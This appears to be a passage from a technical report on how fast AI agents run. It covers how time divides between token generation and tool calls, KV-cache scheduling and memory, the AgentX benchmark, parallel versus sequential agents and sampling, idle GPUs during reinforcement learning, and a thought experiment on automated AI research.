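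The comparison doesn't isolate speed, because the two models may write very different amounts to answer the same question. Both used the "xhigh" reasoning setting, but OpenAI and Anthropic each decide what that means for their own models. Sol ran in Codex and Fable in Claude Code, which have different instructions and tools. The tests were three days apart, and the load on a service can change in that time. Cerebras says Sol Ultrafast generates output 11 times as fast as Fable 5, but it finished the exam only seven times as fast. Sol may have written more per question, or other delays may have taken up more of its time, and we can't tell which from the totals.

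The questions are also independent, so a tester could run hundreds of them at once. The total time for the exam is a poor measure of the delay a customer would experience.

Er's other, much more informative test compared GPT-5.6 Sol at both speeds on GDPval, a benchmark of professional tasks such as legal briefs and financial models. Both speeds were tested on the same day, in Codex and at medium reasoning. Ultrafast finished the tasks 5.6 times as fast with no loss of quality. By Amdahl's law, the 14-fold generation speedup that OpenAI advertises would produce this overall speedup if generation took 88% of the original time. With the 11-fold speedup implied by Artificial Analysis' figures, the share is 90%.

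A seller ran this test on work that consists largely of reasoning and writing, but it is good evidence that generating tokens takes up most of the time in some tasks. Even for these tasks, the overall speedup falls far short of the advertised multiple. Because generation took 88% of the time, speeding it up could make the work at most about 8.7 times as fast.

### Shortening tool time

Engineers can also reduce the share of time that tools take by making them faster, running several at once or starting them before the model calls them.

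Zhu and colleagues found that 78 of the 418 hours Codex spent waiting for tool results went to things other than running the tools, such as starting the command or passing back its output. They suspect that the longest of these delays were waits for the user's approval, so letting the agent run safe commands without asking might save more time than a faster computer would.

The tools can also be made faster. *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads* found that storing web search results and reusing them for other users saved 19.3% of total search time in one application. In another test, eight coding agents installing software at once took an average of 66 seconds when they shared 128 processor cores, and 54 seconds when each had 16 cores to itself. Giving the agents more cores sped up some heavy computing tasks so much that the model became the main delay.

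Running several tools at once has had less effect in practice. In Copilot, 93% of tool batches contained a single call, and most of the rest contained two or three. Agents can safely read several files together, but an edit or a build usually has to wait for earlier steps to finish. File reads take only tens of milliseconds, so overlapping them saves almost no tool time. Requesting the files together saves more time by reducing the number of model calls. An agent that requests three files at once makes one model call instead of three, and at the Copilot median the two avoided calls would have taken more than ten seconds. Cognition's search agent also needed fewer model calls when it ran more searches at a time.

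An agent's software can also start a tool while the model is still writing. For instance, it could open a file as soon as the model has named it, or start running tests because it guesses that the model will ask for them after an edit. In Copilot, 97% of tool batches overlapped at least partly with a model call, but only 7.7% of total tool time overlapped. Batches shorter than half a second overlapped almost completely, while for those of 30 seconds or more, 95% of the time did not overlap.

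Starting a tool during the model call can save no more time than the call lasts. Copilot's build tool took 78 seconds on average, so starting it at the beginning of a typical five-second call would save about 6% of the wait. Very fast generation reduces the saving further, because a 247-token answer at 750 tokens per second takes only a third of a second. To save more, the software would have to guess several calls ahead, and a wrong guess wastes computing time or, if the tool changes files, may do damage. Early starts are therefore suitable mainly for reading and searching, which are already quick.

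Faster tools and faster models are worth more together. In Zhu and colleagues' data, the average turn took 1.7 minutes of model time and 2.5 minutes of tool time. Halving the tool time would make the turn 1.4 times as fast, and making the whole model call ten times as fast, including the wait for the first token, would make it 1.6 times as fast. Doing both would make it three times as fast. A buyer who has already sped up the tools therefore has more reason to pay for a faster model, and vice versa.

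### Which tasks gain most

Faster token generation helps most when an agent reasons or writes at length and its tools respond quickly. Such work includes writing legal briefs, building financial models and answering questions about data the agent already has, and it could become several times as fast. Model time also takes up most of an ordinary coding turn, in which the agent reads files and makes small edits. However, each model call is so short that a faster chip helps little unless the provider also shortens the wait for the first token.

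The opposing view is right about agents that run long builds, operate desktop software or carry out experiments. For some of them, removing all model time would cut total time by less than a third. The kind of tool matters more than the number of calls. *Semantics, Workflows, and Infrastructure* (2026), a study of an agent platform with more than 10,000 GPUs, also found that waiting times differed between categories of tool.

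The share of an agent's time spent generating tokens can vary from job to job, even within a single field. *La Agente Óptima* (2026) describes agents that plan and run scientific computations. In one session, an agent using GPT-5.5 tested 80 candidate porous materials. The session lasted 80 minutes and included 162 model calls, but the scientific computation took less than five minutes. In another project, on cobalt, the computation took 4.87 hours of GPU time.

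Suppose each job needs 75 minutes of the agent's own work, and a fast service cuts this to 15. The materials job would then take 20 minutes instead of 80. The cobalt job would still take more than five hours, compared with a little over six at standard speed.

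## What sits idle between model calls

While the cobalt calculations ran, the agent had nothing for the model to do. A machine reserved for that agent would have sat idle, but a shared machine using continuous batching would have given the agent's slot in the batch to someone else's request.

Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Idleness Is Relative*, replayed up to 120 recorded coding sessions at once, with the original pauses for tools and people. At high load the GPUs were over 90% busy in most runs, whichever scheduling method the researchers used. The methods differed mainly in how much of this busy time the GPUs spent recomputing contexts whose KV caches were no longer in memory.

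A pause between model calls can waste memory, because a waiting session computes nothing but its KV cache takes up as much room as it did during generation. The amount of waste depends on the duty cycle, the share of a session's lifetime in which the model is working on it. At a duty cycle of 5%, an operator needs about 20 open sessions to fill one slot and has to store all 20 caches.

### The caches of four Microsoft applications

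Arya and colleagues estimated how much memory waiting sessions would need in practice. Their Deep Research records cover 17.0 million model calls in 691,000 sessions over eight days, and their Enterprise Chat records cover 104 million calls in 13.2 million sessions on one day. The two smaller sets come from Enterprise Assistant, a productivity tool that uses one model, and from a coding agent. They left the coding agent out of the memory estimates because its log lists tool runs and other events instead of model calls.

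The median pause between calls, counting waits for both tools and people, was 8.4 seconds in Deep Research, 9.9 in Enterprise Assistant and 7.9 in Enterprise Chat. But 1% of pauses lasted longer than about 20 minutes in Deep Research, 50 in Enterprise Assistant and 93 in Enterprise Chat, and one Deep Research session resumed after 7.9 days.

Most idle time falls between turns, when the system is waiting for the user. In Deep Research, gaps between turns made up only 7.0% of all gaps but 92.6% of idle time. In Enterprise Chat, they made up 27.4% of gaps and 97.3% of idle time. Users therefore cause far more idle time than slow tools do, even in Deep Research, which makes most of its model calls without waiting for them.

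Arya and colleagues converted tokens to bytes using the Llama-2-70B rate of about a third of a megabyte per token for every model, and the estimates below are proportional to that rate. For a model with a much smaller cache, such as DeepSeek-V3, they would be about a fifth as large. The percentages don't depend on the rate.

On this assumption, the cache of a median Deep Research session peaks at about 28 gigabytes. One session in a hundred needs more than 88 gigabytes, which exceeds an H100's entire memory. The researchers then supposed that the operator holds each session's cache at its peak size from the first call to the last. At the busiest moment, 11,358 sessions were open, and their caches would total 501.8 terabytes. That would fill the memory of about 6,300 H100s and leave no room for the models. The model would be working on a session for only 5.6% of the time the session's cache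 was held.

At that duty cycle, it takes about 18 sessions to keep one slot busy. Their caches would average 44 gigabytes each, so together they would need almost 800 gigabytes of memory, the capacity of ten H100s.

No sensible operator would do this, and Arya and colleagues call the estimate deliberately pessimistic. They also calculated the effect of dropping a session's cache after a set time without a call. A one-hour limit cuts the peak 3.6-fold, by 361 terabytes to 140.8. The share of calls that have to recompute their context rises only from 4.07% to 4.53%, or about 78,000 extra recomputations over the eight days, because few sessions come back after such a long gap.

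Shorter limits free more memory but cause more recomputation. With a 15-minute limit, memory peaks at 97.2 terabytes and 5.2% of calls recompute. That share rises to 6.7% with a five-minute limit and 14.1% with a one-minute limit. At one minute, more than half of the added recomputation comes from sessions that were only waiting for a tool.

Enterprise Chat needs even more memory, although its sessions are shorter and its median cache is about 40% the size of Deep Research's. About 349,000 chat sessions were open at once, and holding all their caches would take 9,749 terabytes. Holding them would also help less, because chat calls reuse much less of their context than Deep Research calls. Nearly two thirds of chat calls went to a different model from the call before, and one model can't use another's cache.

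### Keep, discard, move or compress

Keeping a waiting session's cache in HBM gives the fastest restart, but other sessions can't use the space. Discarding it frees the space at once but requires a full prefill when the session returns.

Moving the cache to DRAM, the server's ordinary main memory, is a compromise. A typical H100 server has 640 gigabytes of HBM and about a terabyte of DRAM. Quilici and colleagues describe a test on AMD hardware in which loading the cache of a 32,000-token context from DRAM took about 0.32 seconds, while recomputing it took about 2.5 seconds. The advantage grows with context length because transfer time rises in proportion to length and prefill time rises faster. However, many tools finish within a few hundred milliseconds, and moving a long cache out and back can take longer than that. Chat services can move a cache after every turn because people take much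 longer than tools to reply.

An operator can also compress the cache to a quarter of its size by storing each number in 4 bits instead of 16. Arya and colleagues compared compression with discarding by replaying the busiest hour of Deep Research, which had 176,007 calls in 9,486 sessions. Keeping every cache through that hour would have taken 47.0 terabytes, but they limited storage to 4.7 terabytes.

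| What happens when memory is full | Calls that recompute their context |
|---|---|
| Discard the least recently used cache | 62.9% |
| Discard the cache whose next use is furthest away | 31.1% |
| Compress the least recently used cache and keep it in HBM | 13.6% |
| Compress it and move it to DRAM, with as much DRAM as HBM | 9.5% |
| The same, with twice as much DRAM as HBM | 5.6% |

The second policy did much worse than simple compression, even though it relies on perfect knowledge of the future, which no real scheduler has. Compression did better because it lets more caches fit in memory. Discarding the least recently used cache would do equally well with four times the memory, at 13.35%. When memory was reduced further, to 2% of the full requirement, the second policy beat compression because even the compressed copies no longer fitted.

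The last row is close to the minimum of 5.4%, the share of calls that have no earlier cache to use because the replay starts empty. Reaching such low rates through DRAM would require moving an average of 285 gigabytes per second between the two kinds of memory across all the machines.

These results are somewhat optimistic. The replay treats all the machines' memory as one pool and ignores the time needed to compress or move a cache. Counting the extra data that 4-bit storage needs would raise the 13.6% to between 15% and 19%. Compression may also make the model's answers worse. In earlier tests of Llama 2 models, 4-bit caches together with compressed weights lowered average accuracy by at most about one point, but those tests used single requests. Errors could matter more in a session where the model keeps working from the same compressed context.

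### Sending a session back to the right machine

A cache also has to be on the machine that receives the next call. Arya and colleagues could see which deployment, a separately running copy of a model, handled each call. Deep Research sessions took an average of 88.9% of their context from the cache when they stayed on the same deployment, and 29.0% when the next call went to another deployment of the same model in the same region.

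Moves like that accounted for only about 2% of calls. But Deep Research also switches between models, and the average session used 4.5 deployments. If deployments can't share caches, 20.2% of calls in the busiest hour would have to recompute their context even with unlimited memory. That would fall to 5.4% if each session had one cache that every deployment could use. Some of the difference is probably unavoidable, because it includes the first call to each new model.

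Quilici and colleagues found the same problem within a single group of GPUs. They ran MiniMax M3, an open Chinese model, on four GB200 GPUs, each with its own quarter of the cache memory. With 32 sessions open, 28.8% of the input came from the cache, although 96.0% could have. Whenever a session with a 300,000-token context went to a GPU that didn't have that context in its cache, the GPU recomputed the whole context.

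One remedy is to send each session to the same machine every time, but if too many busy sessions share a machine, they queue there while processors elsewhere sit idle. Pauses can cause this imbalance even when sessions were evenly spread at the start, because the sessions on one machine may all become active again at the same time. Routing software therefore weighs the amount of cached text on each machine against that machine's current load.

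### Continuum's time limits

A scheduler that discards the least recently used cache does so regardless of what each session is waiting for. If one session began reading a file two seconds ago and another has just started a ten-minute test run, the scheduler discards the file-reading session's cache first, even though that cache will be needed sooner.

*Continuum* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a scheduler of the same name that gives each waiting cache a time limit based on the tool. If the tool finishes within the limit, the session resumes at once; otherwise, the scheduler releases the memory.

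The argument for keeping caches in HBM applies even when reloading is fast. A session whose cache has moved to DRAM must wait for running requests to free enough HBM before it can reload, and this can happen after every tool call. InferCept, an earlier system, compares the overhead of reloading with that of holding the memory but doesn't count this wait, so it rarely keeps a cache in HBM when transfers are fast.

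Continuum chooses the time limit that maximises

chance that the tool finishes in time × (queueing delay × *η* + reload time) − time limit

It estimates the chance from earlier runs of the same tool. The time limit counts against reserving the memory, because other requests can't use that memory until the limit expires. The factor *η* measures how reliably a session that has made many calls has few left to make. If every session makes the same number of calls, *η* is 1, and letting older sessions resume promptly finishes them sooner. If the number of calls already made doesn't help predict how many remain, *η* is 0 and avoiding the queue has no value in the formula.

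Suppose a command finishes within one second in 80% of cases and within 30 seconds in 95%. Suppose also that the queue takes four seconds, reloading takes half a second and *η* is 1. A one-second limit scores 0.8 × 4.5 − 1 = 2.6, while a 30-second limit scores 0.95 × 4.5 − 30 = −25.7, so the scheduler would keep the cache for up to one second. Without a queue, the one-second limit would score −0.6, and the scheduler would release the memory immediately.

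Li and colleagues compared Continuum with the standard vLLM scheduler, InferCept and Autellix, which gives priority to agents that have used less of the machine so far. They replayed software-repair and web-search tasks on models with 8 to 70 billion parameters. With Continuum, tasks finished 1.12 to 3.66 times as fast, and throughput was 1.10 to 3.22 times as high. At an unnamed inference company, a real coding agent finished up to 8.18 times as fast. On eight H100s, Continuum completed 144.9 agent steps per minute, compared with 93.4 for vLLM and 114.8 for ThunderAgent, a scheduler that chooses which session to remove by context length.

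The replayed tasks suited this method because they involved no people and their tools took an average of 0.9 seconds in software repair and 1.9 in web search. Even in these tasks, a tool's name was a poor predictor of how long it would take. The slowest 10% of commands labelled "cd", which switches to another folder, took 94.1% of the total time for that label. Continuum labels a command by its first word, so the slow ones probably changed folder and then ran something slow.

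### MORI's ranking by idleness

MORI, the scheduler in Xia and colleagues' paper, shares three authors with Continuum but doesn't try to predict how long individual tools will take. It relies on the fact that coding sessions tend to go through busy phases of many quick tool calls and idle phases of long waits. After a gap of under two seconds, the next gap was also under two seconds 75–81% of the time. Longer gaps accounted for 99% of all gap time.

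For each session, MORI calculates

idleness = tool time ÷ (tool time + model time)

over the last five model calls and the gaps after them. Waits for a person count as tool time. Consider a session in which each model call takes five seconds and each file read takes 0.2. Its idleness is about 4%. If it then starts a test suite that is still running after a minute, its idleness reaches 71%.

MORI keeps the caches of the least idle sessions in HBM and those of the next group in DRAM, and discards the rest. The cutoffs depend on how much HBM and DRAM the server has, so the operator doesn't have to decide how long a wait counts as idle. MORI mostly leaves caches where they are until space runs short, because moving them takes time. If a session is ready to continue but doesn't fit in HBM, MORI can remove another session whose current tool has run for at least as long as that session's last model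 call.

MORI also limits what goes into DRAM. The other schedulers that Xia and colleagues tested sent every displaced cache there and, when DRAM filled up, discarded the least recently used ones, often shortly before a session needed them. As a result, they typically had to recompute 11–26% of the text they could have reused, compared with 1.3% for MORI.

The comparison covered MORI and three rival schedulers (SGLang's own, ThunderAgent and Continuum) across three models and three sets of recorded coding sessions. All four schedulers could use DRAM. With 120 concurrent sessions, MORI's throughput was on average 64% higher than the best rival's, and its 90th-percentile time to first token was 72% lower. Continuum handled the long, variable waits in these sessions poorly. It kept caches in HBM for only 6–36% of tool calls in two of the sets, and for 1–2% in the third, whose records lack tool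 names.

MORI helped little when memory was plentiful. With 20 sessions and a small model, it was at most 1% ahead on two sets and 8% ahead on the third. When memory was scarcest, its 90th-percentile time to first token approached 50 seconds. Quilici and colleagues put the normal range for agent services at 0.2 to 5 seconds, so an operator of an interactive service would probably stop accepting sessions before reaching the loads where MORI gains most.

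In a separate test, Xia and colleagues kept the total cache memory constant but moved 60% of the HBM share to DRAM. MORI still had 24% higher throughput than the best rival with all of its HBM. Better placement can therefore replace a good deal of expensive memory if many sessions are waiting at any moment.

### Replaying whole sessions in AgentX

One of the three sets of sessions came from SemiAnalysis' AgentX benchmark. Most earlier hardware benchmarks send unrelated requests of a fixed length, such as 8,000 tokens in and 1,000 out, and never return to the same context. According to SemiAnalysis' *A Brief Overview of Agentic Workloads*, their results mostly reflect the chip and its low-level software. With agents, storing and moving caches and routing sessions also matter.

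SemiAnalysis' *AgentX Methodology* describes how the test replays 393 recorded Claude Code sessions, using synthetic text with the same lengths and the same repetition between calls as the original. A simulated agent sends a request, waits for the whole answer, pauses for as long as the tool or person took in the recording, and then sends the next request. It starts any sub-agents at the recorded points and waits for them to finish where the original did. The test keeps a fixed number of sessions open for an hour, but the number of requests in progress varies as some sessions pause and others start several sub-agents.

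The median pause was 3.84 seconds, and about 10% of pauses lasted longer than a minute. SemiAnalysis calculates that the median request could, in principle, take 99.2% of its input from the cache.

Much then depends on memory capacity. Running DeepSeek V4 Pro, an eight-GPU B200 server had room in HBM for 22 million tokens of cache, about half the B300 server's 43 million. The B300 has only 50% more HBM, but the model's weights take up the same space on both, so nearly all of the extra memory goes to caches. With 384 sessions open, the B300 server took 91% of its input from caches in HBM and 1.4% from DRAM. With 196 sessions, the B200 server took 73% from HBM and nearly 20% from DRAM. The B200 server therefore reused about the same share of its input with half as many sessions, and relied more on DRAM, which is slower. Once Quilici and colleagues allow for the B300's higher cost, the two perform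 about equally, except that the B300 can reach a higher maximum throughput.

Some systems that did well with short, unrelated requests did much worse in AgentX. AMD's MI355X could run Kimi K3 on such requests from the day the model was released, but with vLLM it was unusable for long sessions in the first week. AMD had spent six months improving disaggregated serving on the fixed-length test, but in AgentX this work brought only slight gains at high throughput and made fast service worse. For MiniMax M3, NVIDIA's ordinary eight-GPU servers had higher throughput per dollar than its 72-GPU racks, partly because the racks' routing software had to track so many long contexts that it became a bottleneck.

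Fixing the cache software can bring larger gains than faster chips would. AMD's serving program ATOM found cached text in nine out of ten cases but discarded the match because a small part of the stored state was missing. After a repair, ATOM reused 96.45% of its input, up from 5.6%, with 48 sessions open. A benchmark without repeated context would not have revealed the fault. In vLLM, using DRAM to store what no longer fitted in HBM, instead of recomputing it, raised DeepSeek V4's output throughput by 81.7%.

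Buyers have started to ask for such tests. Shan, Ibarra and Quilici (2026) write in *The Iron(wood) Throne* that their first results for Google's TPUv7 chip, in September, used single-turn requests. The chip had up to 50% better performance per dollar than the B200 and B300 on that test, but many of Google's customers wanted AgentX results. A second benchmark, Artificial Analysis' *AA-AgentPerf*, also replays coding sessions with tool delays, and it reports how many agents a system can serve per megawatt at a given overall speed.

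AgentX is a better test of waits for tools than of waits for people. SemiAnalysis capped every pause at five minutes, partly so that a run can finish in an hour and partly because Anthropic keeps caches for five minutes by default. But in the Microsoft records, most idle time came from pauses between turns, and some lasted far longer. A server's AgentX score is therefore a poor guide to how many unfinished conversations it could hold through long pauses. For now, the benchmark also leaves out solid-state drives, which are slower than DRAM but could hold many more of these caches.

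### When memory runs out before speed

Whether memory limits the number of sessions depends on the duty cycle and the length of the contexts. The B300 server could hold about 384 AgentX sessions in HBM. At 50 tokens per second, a session with the median call of 444 output tokens and the median pause of 3.84 seconds would spend 8.9 seconds of each 12.7-second cycle generating. If prefill took no time, 384 such sessions would keep about 268 requests in the batch. A batch that large might well slow generation so much that the operator would have to stop adding users before memory ran out.

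At Deep Research's 5.6% duty cycle, the same 384 sessions would supply a batch of only about 22. The processors would have plenty of spare capacity, but HBM would have no room for more sessions. If contexts were a tenth as long, the server could hold ten times as many sessions and the batch would rise to about 215. Memory is therefore the tighter limit when contexts are long and people leave them open, unless the operator moves or drops the waiting caches.

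Faster generation frees memory only as far as it shortens the time a session needs its cache. Going from 50 to 200 tokens per second would cut the AgentX cycle from 12.7 seconds to 6.1. Each task would occupy memory for about half as long, so the same server could handle about twice as many. At a duty cycle of 5.6%, making the model four times as fast would shorten a session by only 4%. By contrast, Microsoft could cut its peak memory by 72% with a one-hour limit on idle caches. Processors that keep everything in SRAM have much less room for waiting sessions, so being able to move caches elsewhere during a pause matters even more for them.

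Growth in computing power also doesn't fully show how many more agents the world's chips can serve. In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, Li estimates for Epoch AI that capacity for 8-bit arithmetic grew 2.6-fold, while capacity for agent work grew almost twice as much.

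## Whether many parallel agents can replace one fast agent

Running more agents at once helps customers who can split up their work. A law firm that needs summaries of 1,000 contracts can give one contract to each of 1,000 slow agents and have all the summaries within a minute or two, while paying the price of slow tokens. A programmer with one bug to fix usually can't divide the job, because they need to read the error message before they know which file to open next.

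### The critical path

Suppose a job has 100 equal steps, and 20 of them form a chain in which each step needs the result of the one before. A single agent takes 100 units of time. If the other 80 steps can run alongside the chain, the chain is the job's critical path, meaning its longest sequence of dependent steps. Five agents then finish in 20 units, and a sixth would not shorten the job. If the 80 steps can start only after the chain is complete, the critical path is 21 steps, and even 80 agents need 21 units. In either case, adding agents can make the job at most five times as fast.

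A faster model shortens every step, including the 20 in the chain. If the steps consist only of generating tokens, one agent that is 15 times as fast finishes in 6.7 units, sooner than any number of slow agents could. Five fast agents would finish in 1.3 units, because the gains from speed and parallelism multiply.

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Coordination*, measured the critical paths of agents that answer hard questions by searching the web. A main agent gives subtasks to several subagents and waits until all of them have reported back. Then

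critical steps = main agent's steps + steps of the slowest subagent in each round of delegation

Dividing the total number of steps by the number of critical steps gives an idealised speedup. If the main agent takes 10 steps and its three subagents take 5, 5 and 20, the total is 40 steps, of which 30 are critical, so the speedup is 1.33. If the subagents had taken 10 steps each, the speedup would have been 2.

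On BrowseComp, a benchmark of hard-to-find facts, the speedup was 1.39 for DeepSeek V4 Pro and 1.67 for Qwen3.8-Max. These figures leave out tool delays and the time spent passing messages. Delegating to subagents did more for accuracy, raising the share of correct answers from 67.4% to 75.3% for DeepSeek V4 Pro and from 63.2% to 72.3% for Qwen3.8-Max.

Ling-3-Flash, a smaller model, had a speedup of 1.69 but lost a point of accuracy, so a high speedup can mean subagents are doing useless work. After Wu and colleagues trained it to delegate, subagents raised its accuracy from 66.5% to 73.5%, with almost the same speedup.

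Other developers use far larger teams. According to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026), Moonshot AI trained Kimi K2.5 to run up to 100 subagents, and Kimi K2.6 can run up to 300. Moonshot also counts critical steps to distinguish progress from padding.

### One long chain of reasoning or many short ones

An operator can also use parallel runs on a single question. In parallel sampling, the model answers several times independently, and software picks the most common answer or the one that passes the most tests. The alternative is sequential reasoning, in which the model continues or revises its earlier work. Published comparisons of the two methods have conflicting results.

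Sharma and Chopra (2025), in *The Sequential Edge*, gave both methods the same token budget. They tested five open models on two sets of competition maths problems (AIME) and on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Each model made three, six or nine attempts of up to 4,096 tokens each. Sequential reasoning was more accurate in 43 of the 45 comparisons. These are some of the results with six attempts:

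| Model | Test | Sequential | Parallel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | AIME 2025 | 76.7% | 30.0% |
| Qwen3-235B | GPQA-Diamond | 80.3% | 68.2% |
| Kimi-K2 | AIME 2025 | 63.3% | 43.3% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | AIME 2025 | 60.0% | 53.3% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | GPQA-Diamond | 72.7% | 71.2% |

An AIME set has only 30 questions, so a gap of a few points may be due to chance. The token limit probably explains part of the larger gaps. Reasoning models often write more than 10,000 tokens on an AIME problem, so an independent attempt can run out of tokens before reaching an answer. A sequential run can continue from where it stopped.

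*Understanding Performance Gap Between Parallel and Sequential Sampling in Large Reasoning Models* (Gu, De and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite on competition maths and programming problems. The researchers let Qwen3, Gemini 2.5 and smaller DeepSeek-R1 models reason for as long as they needed, and compared equal numbers of solutions instead of equal numbers of tokens. When the models could see their earlier answers, they reasoned less and tended to repeat themselves. On one problem, Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the same wrong program on its fifth, seventh and eighth attempts. Adding up to 32,000 tokens of irrelevant text did not reduce accuracy, so the researchers mainly attribute the gap to a lack of exploration. Since the later sequential attempts used fewer tokens, we can't tell from this experiment which method works better for a fixed number of tokens.

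Parallel sampling works best when each attempt is long enough to reach an answer and the best answer can be chosen reliably. Gemini 2.5 Flash solved 62% of the programming problems with a single attempt, and 78% when hidden tests picked the best of eight. But extra attempts help little if all of them are too short. *Let Me Think!* (Mirtaheri, Edelman and colleagues, 2025) describes problems about connections in a network for which one long chain of reasoning can match exponentially many short ones. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) tested Gemma 3 on long tasks with many dependent steps. Voting among short answers helped only marginally, and much less than using the same number of tokens for step-by-step reasoning.

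Sequential reasoning takes longer than parallel attempts, but a fast service can shorten it. Sharma and Chopra's budget for six attempts was 24,576 tokens. At 54 tokens per second, a sequential run that used the whole budget would take 7.6 minutes, while six parallel attempts would finish in 76 seconds. At 750 tokens per second, the sequential run would take 33 seconds. For problems that need a long chain of reasoning, a fast model could give the better answer in less than half the time of parallel attempts at 54 tokens per second.

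A model can also branch in the middle of its reasoning. *Parason* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained an eight-billion-parameter model to mark the parts of its reasoning that could run in parallel. Some branches are subtasks whose results are all needed, and others are alternative attempts at the same step. On AIME 2024 problems, the model generated about 1.7 times as many tokens in total as on its longest path. The measured speedups were smaller, from 1.38 to 1.62 times. The hardest problems took an average of 487 seconds instead of 716.

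Branching raised accuracy most when time was short. Training that rewarded parallel subtasks raised accuracy from 16.8% to 34.7% when the longest path was limited to 2,048 tokens, but only from 70.2% to 75.7% when the limit was 24,576 tokens.

### Teams of agents

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team on six benchmarks, using the same tools and computing budgets. Teams performed 0.3% worse on average across all tasks, but the results varied widely.

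Teams did best on financial analysis, where a central coordinator raised the average score from 34.9% to 63.1%. One agent could read the news while others studied company filings and operations. Teams did worst in a crafting game, where a single agent scored 56.8% and the teams 17.0% to 34.6%. A single agent could look up a recipe, place the materials and craft the object in three turns. A team assigned one agent to research the recipe and another to check an inventory that every agent could already see. On software repair, the single agent scored 52.2% and the teams 44.4% to 51.1%, though that test used only 20 tasks.

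Coordination overhead was 58% for agents that worked independently and 515% for the most elaborate kind of team. Agents also passed on one another's mistakes. Kim and colleagues estimate that independent teams amplified errors by a factor of 17.2, while a central coordinator that checked the work limited this to 4.4.

They also found that when a single agent already scored above 45%, teams tended to do worse than it did. That threshold may not apply to newer models or other tasks, since Qwen3.8-Max and DeepSeek V4 Pro started well above it on BrowseComp and still gained eight or nine points from subagents.

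A team of agents may do better than a single agent partly because it uses more tokens and each agent has a shorter context. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) gave single agents and five kinds of team equal budgets of thinking tokens, on questions that require several linked facts. The single agents did as well or better, except when they had trouble using their context. Web research often causes this trouble because search results pile up. Subagents keep those results out of the main agent's context by returning only short reports.

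Open-ended problems leave more room for parallel work. In *SwarmResearch*, Virk, Edds and colleagues (2026) divided a budget of 60 attempts between parallel agents and successive rounds. Of the fixed divisions, 20 agents with 3 rounds did best on two of five optimisation tasks, while 15 agents with 4 rounds, 10 with 6, and 5 with 12 did best on one task each. The division into 30 agents with 2 rounds was never the best. Agents in long serial runs kept refining one approach and missed better ones, but using too many agents left too few rounds to improve on a good idea. A coordinating model that chose when to branch and when to continue beat the best fixed division on four of the five tasks.

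### The slowest attempts in reinforcement learning

During the reinforcement learning stage of training, a model attempts many tasks, software scores the attempts, and the training program adjusts the model's weights to make success more likely. In the standard method, the program can't update the weights until every attempt in the current step has finished, so slow generation can delay training even when thousands of attempts run at once. Slow, cheap tokens otherwise seem well suited to this work, because nobody is waiting to read any single attempt.

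A few attempts take much longer than the rest. *RollPacker* (2025) reported that generating attempts took about 70% of each training step. Three quarters of the answers were about 1,100 tokens or shorter, but the longest reached 16,000. In *Libra*'s (2026) tests of a coding agent, the longest 10% of attempts accounted for more than half of the generation time.

*TIDE* (Jacob, Borjigin-Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured how much GPU time is wasted waiting for the slowest attempts to finish. When a model was learning to write database queries on eight H200 GPUs, 99% of attempts finished within 36 seconds, but the last took 157 seconds. Across four test setups, 12.7% to 30.0% of GPU time was wasted because GPUs had no attempts left to run, and another 2.5% to 9.8% because the remaining GPUs were decoding very small batches.

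The waste can be larger as a share of generation time alone. *BubbleSpec* (2026) puts the idle gaps at more than 60% in some cases. In the traces for *BatchGen* (2026), the final attempts took 30–80% of generation time, with at most one active attempt for every two GPUs on average. *DORA* (2026) notes that more computing power can't shorten this final stage, because memory limits decoding speed.

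One remedy is to give the idle GPUs other work. TIDE moves the last unfinished attempts onto a few GPUs, which keeps the batches there larger, and uses the other GPUs to start training on the finished attempts. It still waits for every attempt to finish before updating the weights, so the training method doesn't change. TIDE made training up to 1.36 times as fast.

Another remedy is to train asynchronously instead of waiting. The model learns from attempts that a slightly older version of itself produced, which keeps the GPUs busier but can make training less stable. Even then, the program usually scores each attempt against others at the same task, so one slow attempt can still hold up the rest. In an example from *Pacemaker* (2026), one slow attempt delayed seven finished ones by a factor of 3.2.

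Very long tasks make these problems worse. *QwenGyre* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes how Alibaba trains agents on software projects that take hours and about a million tokens per attempt. The system moves GPUs between generating attempts and training as demand changes. It was up to 1.85 times as fast as switching the whole cluster back and forth between the two, and up to 1.78 times as fast as keeping a fixed group of GPUs for each.

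An operator can also use the idle machines to speed up the slow attempts. BatchGen splits a long attempt across several GPUs and decodes it with 8-bit numbers, which cut generation time by 5–10%. BubbleSpec uses idle GPUs to prepare drafts for speculative decoding. So far, filling idle GPUs with training has brought larger reported gains than speeding up the last attempts, although the tests differ. An operator doing reinforcement learning should therefore probably favour throughput and use faster generation to finish the slowest attempts.

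### A few fast researchers or many slow ones

*LLMs Can Be Faster Than You Think* raised the possibility of machines that think much faster than people without being much smarter. Greenblatt and Lifland, in *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, ask how much faster AI would progress if such machines did the research. The argument is mainly Ryan Greenblatt's. It compares three imaginary companies that each have a total of 10 million H100-years of computing to spend:

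| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to work | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Their quality | Median of today's leading AI companies | Similar to today's leading AI companies | All world-class |

Greenblatt thinks NormalCorp would need at most about a tenth of its year to match what SlowCorp achieved. Moving from NormalCorp to AutomatedCorp brings the same 50-fold increase in time and a larger increase in staff, so it should also speed up progress at least tenfold. Greenblatt's best guess is 20-fold. People who expect much less from automation have to explain why the second 50-fold increase in time would help much less than the first.

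AutomatedCorp is a hypothetical AI company with 200,000 AI researchers, each working 50 times as fast as a person. The 50-fold speedup includes a factor of three for working around the clock, so only part of it comes from faster thinking.

The comparison changes speed, numbers and quality at once, but Greenblatt's allowance for coordination problems helps to separate them. Greenblatt assumes that beyond 4,000 people, output grows only as the number of workers to the power of 0.3. Fifty times as many people would then do 3.2 times as much work, while the same people working 50 times as fast would do 50 times as much. This is a severe penalty for large teams; a commenter on the Alignment Forum copy of *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D* called 0.4, a milder exponent, about the harshest they had heard of.

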